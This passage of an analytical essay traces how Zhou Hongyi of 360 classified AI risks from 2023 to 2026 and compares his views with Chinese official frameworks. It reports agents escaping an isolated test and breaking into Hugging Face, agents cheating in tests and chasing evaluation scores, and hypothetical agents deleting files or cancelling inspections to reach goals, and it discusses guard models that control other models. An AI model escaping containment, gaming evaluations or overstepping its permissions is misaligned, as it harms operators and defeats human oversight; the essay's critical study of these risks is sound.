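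Leniency is compatible with his proposal from the previous year, because a regulator could require an evaluation before a model's release and still give its developer time to correct mistakes afterwards. But it is difficult to decide which mistakes are "general". Zhou accepted that hallucinations could pose security risks in policymaking, legal interpretation and business decisions, and he recommended checking answers against professional databases and current information online. However, neither report includes a rule for separating tolerable errors from serious ones.

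Jia and colleagues would set safeguards according to where people use the model. They would make real-time checking against authoritative sources compulsory in medicine and justice, ask for references and confidence ratings in news and information searches, and leave such safeguards optional for creative work. They illustrate the danger with a test of a search engine's chatbot on 50 commonly prescribed drugs. Only 54 percent of its 500 answers agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22 percent could lead to serious harm or death. A single policy of tolerance would cover both drug designers and patients, but Zhou's argument about creativity supports it only for the designers.

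Zhou also asked for policies to support leading companies that combine security with AI, and 360 would have been an obvious candidate. His two requests would have reduced the regulatory risk for companies selling models and increased support for companies selling protection against them.

Zhou also named the security of company knowledge bases and of agents as concerns, and agents became much more prominent in his later proposals.

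### Common wording and possible influence

Zhou's wording is closest to the Initiative's in the principles. His four (secure, benevolent, credible and controllable) were public a week before the Initiative appeared in English. The Initiative called for AI to be "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" and asked countries to develop it "for good". Three of Zhou's four words dated from June, so he did not need the Initiative as a model.

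The government's work on AI security did not depend on Zhou either. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology traces its work to its 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI and its 2022 AI security framework. Chinese specialists were therefore writing about AI in these terms before ChatGPT existed.

Zhou's small screening model, which used AI to guard AI, also came two months before the Initiative encouraged "the use of AI technologies to prevent AI risks". But that phrase is much more general, and Zhou's competitors soon had similar products. Zhou also predicted AI self-awareness in February 2023, before TC260 listed it in September 2024, by which time it had disappeared from his own reported lists. The idea of a machine that wakes up and turns on people is too familiar for the order of dates to prove anything.

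In November 2024, when 任 and 杨 asked Zhou about the security challenges of AI, he divided them by remedy. He said conventional security tools could deal with software flaws and malicious code, while "using models to control models" could deal with voice-cloning fraud and hallucination. The second group combines a crime with a model's own mistake, which the Framework separates. The Framework was already out by then, and if Zhou had been following it, he would probably have used its classes.

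Zhou had ways to influence officials and to learn from them. These included the CPPCC, the Wuzhen report and his post on the World Internet Conference's AI committee, which works on standards and international governance. China Daily (2025) identifies Zeng Yi, who had signed the pause letter, as co-chair, so Zhou did not chair the committee alone. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a British-based researcher, led the programme that produced the committee's report on AI safety in November 2025.

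The post cannot explain similarities with the first Framework, because Zhou took it up two months after TC260 published that version. It could in principle have mattered for version 2.0, because CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre that organised the drafting, was also one of the World Internet Conference's founders. But this link between the two organisations does not show that anyone passed on an idea. Sheehan and Singer name Alibaba and Huawei among the companies in the acknowledgments and do not mention 360. The list of drafters for TC260's January 2026 guide does not name 360 either, although it ends with "and others".

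### Political content, rights and development

Zhou and the officials differ most over what counts as harmful content. His usual examples are invented facts, fraud e-mails and attack code. Official texts cover these too, but the Measures list political content first, and TC260 includes "ideological security" among the things that AI-generated content can threaten. Sheehan and Singer regard control of politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and expect it to remain so despite the new attention to weapons and loss of control. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* similarly describes a draft national standard as mainly concerned with content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Zhou did link deepfakes to political security in 2024, but he was describing their deliberate use against the state, not political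 content that a chatbot might produce by accident.

The official texts also give more attention to rights. The Measures and the Framework both cover discrimination and intellectual property, which do not appear in the reported versions of Zhou's classes. Zhou did raise privacy in November 2024, when he complained that cars were full of microphones and cameras and that manufacturers kept data on what people said and did inside them. But the data he wanted to protect were more often a company's own secrets. CSET notes that the final national standard has more detail on personal information and copyright than the draft, but questions how far the government can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely.

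Zhou and the official documents differ less on development than their slogans suggest. The Measures, the Initiative and the Framework all call for equal emphasis on development and security (发展和安全并重 in the Chinese text of the Initiative), a formula that was already common when Zhou spoke in August 2023. China Daily's *Experts stress generative AI security* (2023) reports that officials and experts called for a balance between the two that same day. Zhou put more stress on development, most plainly in his reply to the pause letter. But TC260's list of principles follows the equal emphasis with an instruction to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and Sheehan and Singer judge that the government gives development more weight in both rhetoric and practice.

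The two approaches would conflict if a chatbot invented a damaging quotation from a Chinese leader. The quotation would be a hallucination, so under Zhou's March 2025 proposal the company might get time to correct it. It could also be prohibited political content under the Measures, even if no one intended it. Neither China Daily nor Global Times reports which rule Zhou thought should prevail.

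## Agents and loss of control, 2025 to 2026

Until 2025, most of the risks Zhou described came from what a model wrote. Agents changed this, because a model connected to e-mail, databases or machinery can act on its own mistakes. Zhou adjusted his classification, and by October 2026 he was calling loss of control a certainty. He argued well that agents will sometimes disobey, but was much less convincing that people will become unable to stop them.

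### Two classes and a public test, 2025

On 29 May 2025 Zhou spoke in Tianjin at an AI forum for China and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. According to *2025上合组织论坛:周鸿祎提出“以模制模”应对AI安全挑战* (古, 2025), he divided the risks of large models into traditional ones, namely software flaws and supply-chain attacks, and those of AI itself, including hallucination and prompt injection. Agents, which he called "digital employees", could extend these risks to the physical world. An agent that hallucinated or was manipulated by an attacker might send an important e-mail by mistake or stop a production line.

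Zhou now clearly placed hallucination alongside prompt injection in his scheme, and conventional security tools are little use against either. The May version had no class for AI that surpasses people.

A public test of Chinese models that year gives some support for treating AI's flaws separately from conventional ones. Testers found 281 flaws, of which 177, or 63 percent, were specific to large models. The other 104 were conventional, so that class still mattered. The count does not measure how serious the flaws were, and the proportions depend partly on what the testers were looking for. The count also does not measure the risk of loss of control, because an agent can act against its operator's wishes without anyone exploiting a flaw.

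360's white paper followed in November. Hu Zhenquan, who presented it, traced the risks to AI's "genetic defects" and to outside attackers, including state hackers and criminals who use AI to mass-produce attack tools. Huanqiu reports that 360 offered a guard around the model and safeguards inside its own knowledge bases and agent platform. Neither was obviously connected to "future security", the last heading on Hu's list.

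In the May speech Zhou again asked for lenient regulation, this time citing the "safe harbour" principle of the early internet, under which a website generally avoids liability for what its users post if it removes unlawful material after a complaint. That leniency is a poor fit for Zhou's own examples of what agents might do, because a company cannot unsend an e-mail or recover a day's lost production the way a website can take down a post.

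### Security agents and Mythos, March to June 2026

At the CPPCC session in March 2026, Zhou proposed the large-scale use of security agents. He told Global Times that network security faced three challenges. The first was that defenders relied too much on fixed rules and manual checks. The second was "hacker agents", built from the experience of human hackers, which could attack without rest and in large numbers. The third was problems in AI itself, including software flaws and value alignment (getting a model's aims and judgements to match what people want). An agent that went wrong while controlling a car, robot or drone could do physical harm.

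Zhou's remedy was again "using models to control models". In May 2025 he had written the phrase with 制, "to restrain", but 360 now wrote it with 治, "to govern", which is pronounced the same. The remedy had also expanded since 2023, when it meant a small model that screened requests and answers. It now included agents that searched software for flaws, because Zhou expected AI to write so much code that people would give up managing it.

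Zhou was optimistic about these agents, arguing that if AI removed half the flaws in a program and could not find the rest, hackers might not find them either. This holds only if the attackers' AI is no better than the defenders', and three months later he was warning that the Americans' AI was better.

That warning came on 24 June at ISC.AI, the renamed Internet Security Conference. 新浪网's *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026) reproduces his speech on Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Zhou called the model a "network nuclear weapon" and said it had made finding flaws 100 times faster and might have cut the average computing cost of finding a valuable one to less than $1,000. His examples included a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

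Zhou feared a second period of "one-way transparency". In the first, foreign state hackers had hidden from defenders in Chinese networks, a problem he said 360 had spent 20 years solving. In the second, American organisations could use Mythos to search Chinese systems for flaws, while Chinese companies had no access to it and would not know what the Americans had found. He said that Anthropic had given partners such as Microsoft, Google and Apple up to $100 million in credit to check software with Mythos, and that this alliance excluded Chinese companies.

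In the speech, Zhou reversed his November 2023 judgement that technical attacks were relatively easy to solve, saying that the security industry's old remedies no longer worked.

### Unpredictable agents

At a question session during the same conference, Zhou said his biggest worry about agents was uncertainty, ahead of viruses and software flaws. He distinguished agents that follow a set workflow from open-ended ones that receive a goal and work out how to reach it. Open-ended agents are more capable, but their owners cannot predict what they will do. 钛媒体 reports that 360 spent half a year trying to make a safe version of OpenClaw, an open-ended agent that Chinese users call "the lobster", and gave up because it could not solve this problem.

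360's admission of failure is some of the better evidence for Zhou's concern, because the company would have profited from a safe version and had little to gain by admitting it had failed. It turned to more manageable agents, isolated from a customer's internal network and limited to approved tools. This is close to the "cage" Zhou had recommended in July 2023 for the early period of adoption, and he still wanted one three years later, when models were far more capable.

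In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhou called the incident a watershed for AI security, according to 新浪网's *周鸿祎解读Open AI智能体逃逸* (2026).

By September, loss of control was on Zhou's main list of risks. In a talk at Lianyungang, he described three blows to traditional security: AI could find flaws better than people, could use them to attack automatically, and would break through the rules and permissions people set. 财经网 reports that he also warned of agents passing errors to one another inside a company. 新浪网 reported that on 2 September, in Tianjin, he had asked for controls that let people audit agents, intervene and block them. Two weeks later he recommended using models to control models for Beidou, China's satellite navigation system.

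360's AI security laboratory used "loss of control" even more broadly. According to 新浪网, its 17 September report warned of the risk in connection with leaks of sensitive information and unauthorised tool use. Both are serious faults, but a company can suffer either and still be able to switch the agent off.

### The October interview: four facts

Zhou's strongest claim was that loss of control was certain and that the only question was how much harm it would do. He made it to Liu Xiangming, co-founder of 钛媒体, in an interview the site published on 14 October 2026. He said that a pet mouse that escapes is merely lost, but an escaped tiger is dangerous to its owner.

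Zhou began with four facts. First, large models had become agents with "hands and feet", able to operate the systems of companies, factories and cities. Second, AI such as Mythos could find software flaws faster, better and more cheaply than people. Third, developers could put hackers' experience into agents and copy them. A hacker who scores 100 out of 100 is rare, but an attacker could have 1,000 AI hackers that each score 80. Fourth, AI was beginning to improve itself. He said there was no mature method for this yet, but OpenAI and Anthropic had described progress. He compared the danger to a virus that evolves each time doctors find a new drug.

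钛媒体's introduction presents the four facts as Zhou's grounds for certainty. In the interview, he concluded from them only that AI now had great destructive power. The facts help explain why a loss of control could be serious, but only self-improvement bears directly on whether people would lose control, and he had the least evidence for that fact.

### Three ways AI goes wrong

Zhou's case for certainty depends on how he thinks AI goes wrong. People can misuse it, which he did not count as the AI's fault. It can make random errors because models calculate with probabilities. Or it can pursue its given goal in ways nobody intended, which he thought was the most likely. If a task takes ten steps, one of them may conflict with human interests even though the goal is harmless.

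| How AI goes wrong | October 2023 | November 2023 | Zhou's view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by people | Medium term, as malicious use | Mostly medium term, as content security | People can shut it out |
| Random error | Short term, as generated content | Poor fit under content security | People can partly judge it |
| Harmful means to a goal | No clear place | No clear place | Unavoidable |

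The 2026 division is closest to the October 2023 version, which also separated a model's own faults from misuse. The important addition is the pursuit of a goal by harmful means. The nearest class in 2023 was long-term risk, which Zhou defined by AI's superiority to people. But an agent can pursue a goal by harmful means without being superior to people. For example, an ordinary office agent could delete a colleague's files to free space for its task.

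Zhou's most useful change to the classification was probably to separate agents that misunderstand a task from those that understand it but do something unacceptable to complete it. Better fact-checking would help with misunderstandings but would do little to stop an agent from deleting files to complete a task.

### A strong goal without consciousness

Zhou told Liu that a machine without consciousness could still harm people. An agent needs a goal to be useful, and developers train models by rewarding them for success. He argued that this training gives all large models some tendency to use any means available. Developers then add moral training, but Zhou thought it fails when the goal is strong enough. He compared this to disaster films in which respectable people start looting supermarkets within a week of losing water and power.

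In his more extreme examples, an AI ordered to make ballpoint pens might come to see people as competitors for resources, and one that a government asked to stop global warming might treat humanity as part of the problem.

Zhou is right about this, since a scheduling agent that cancels safety inspections to meet a deadline can cause an accident without experiencing anything. There is also evidence that agents pursue scores in unintended ways. Zhou said that agents in 360's own tests would cheat when they could. After the Hugging Face incident, the independent evaluator METR concluded in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them.

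Zhou gave no failure rate for 360's tests, so they do not show that moral training fails whenever a goal is strong. Training that works most of the time could still produce a few failures. A company deciding whether to use an agent has good reason to care how often the training fails and on which tasks.

The argument is still much better than his 2023 forecast that ChatGPT would become self-aware within two to three years, a period that ended in February 2026. In October he replaced the mechanism without reviewing the forecast, and he kept some of the old vocabulary. He said that having a goal gives AI a will, and he called agents a "species", as he had predicted GPT-6 to GPT-8 would be. But he now used the word mainly to mean that agents are less predictable than ordinary software, a claim people can check without deciding whether a machine is conscious.

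Zhou again gave a time frame of two or three years, saying that many of today's stories about dangerous AI might come true by then if self-improvement proved powerful.

### From inevitable errors to inevitable loss of control

Some errors are almost inevitable if people use agents often enough. If an agent has a probability *p* of breaking its operator's rules on any one task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one violation in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in 10,000, the chance is about 63 percent after 10,000 tasks and more than 99.99 percent after 100,000. According to Huanqiu, Zhou had predicted in April that China would have about ten billion agents within three to five years. With that many agents, even a very reliable type would sometimes break its operators' rules.

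Zhou's claim is therefore almost certainly right if "loss of control" only means that agents sometimes disobey. But the calculation does not show that people can no longer manage the system, which is the stronger sense in Tsinghua University's glossary. After an agent breaks a rule, its operator may still notice, stop it and restore the files.

To show that people will lose all control of agents, Zhou would also need to argue that agents will resist correction or act too quickly for anyone to correct them. Self-improvement might support this argument, since he expected it to outpace human understanding. But he said the method was not mature, so it cannot make that outcome certain now.

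Zhou partly conceded the point. When asked about the term, he said he used it slightly differently from the American companies, which were talking about attacks and possible harm to humanity. He later said that loss of control would probably not have very serious consequences today, and that its greatest danger was uncertainty. This position is reasonable, but "AI will sometimes do things we did not expect" would have summarized it more accurately than "loss of control is certain".

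### Danger as advertising

Zhou thought the danger was real but was suspicious of the American companies that described it. He said they had begun promoting self-improvement and announcing the arrival of AGI because Chinese open models had been gaining users and catching up. In his account, they made AGI easier to claim by defining it as AI that could outperform an ordinary person, then publicised their models' security failures as proof of progress. Zhou joked that a company would now be embarrassed to claim AGI unless its model had escaped control or done some hacking.

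He suspected two political motives as well. Leading companies might support strict rules because these would make it harder for smaller companies to catch up, much as nuclear powers support non-proliferation once they have weapons. Fear of AI might also lead Washington to tighten sanctions on China and slow its open models. But he noted that some powerful Americans, including President Trump, did not share the alarm.

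Even so, Zhou rejected the view of some Chinese commentators that the whole subject was a trap. He said the danger was "not a lie", although many of the stories were less mysterious than the companies made them sound.

His suspicion that the companies exaggerate is plausible, but if he is right, parts of his own argument become weaker. He relied on OpenAI and Anthropic for the claim that self-improvement was making progress, and on recent American incidents for examples of agents pursuing goals too hard. In June he had also taken Mythos's abilities at face value, when they supported the case for a Chinese equivalent. METR's investigation is more useful here than either side's account because METR was not selling the agents.

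### 360's own "Mythos"

The same question applies to 360, which launched Tulongfeng (图龙锋), its "Chinese Mythos", at the June conference where Zhou warned about the American Mythos. Tulongfeng is an agent system that looks for software flaws, and its companion, Yitianzhen (仪天阵), automates network defence. Zhou said that Tulongfeng already matched Mythos's abilities, according to 财经网's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业，“旧药方”失灵，中国必须拥有自己的Mythos应对新风险* (2026).

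The evidence was a count of 3,432 flaws, of which regulators had confirmed 105, about 3 percent. By September, 360 was claiming more than 10,000 flaws, including old ones in Windows and Office. Confirmation takes time, so the unconfirmed flaws were not necessarily false. But the count is weak evidence of how hard the flaws were to find, and only a test of both systems on the same software would support the claim of equality. 财经网 labels both this article and its September report as company publicity.

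Zhou said China needed such a product because Chinese defenders should find their own flaws before anyone else does. He also said that 360 and about 20 Chinese hardware and software makers would use it to check critical infrastructure free of charge. This makes the offer more than a sales pitch, though free checks can also bring in paying customers. He did not apply his theory about American companies to his own. The closest he came in October was to say that the recent attention to hacking showed that security companies were a little more skilled than ordinary software companies, a claim that also promotes his own company.

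Zhou wanted only authorised business users to have access to the Chinese version, because unrestricted access would let anyone carry out cyberattacks. That is a sensible precaution, but an American company or government could give the same reason for restricting Mythos. In June he had described the American restrictions as an attempt to monopolise a strategic asset.

Whether models can control other models is a harder question. 360's flaw counts are evidence about finding weaknesses in software, not about whether a security agent can recognise when another agent is about to do something unacceptable. Zhou's plan to fight computing power with computing power also has a practical weakness, because China, as he told 钛媒体, still has much less of it than the leading foreign companies. He hoped to compensate with better engineering and teams of agents.

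His theory of strong goals applies to those agents too. If a strong goal can override moral training in any model, a model whose goal is to catch intruders might shut down a hospital's network to stop a minor attack. Zhou wanted people to be able to observe agents, order them to stop and close the isolated environments they run in. These ordinary controls are the most convincing part of his remedy because they do not depend on a guard agent behaving better than the agent it guards.
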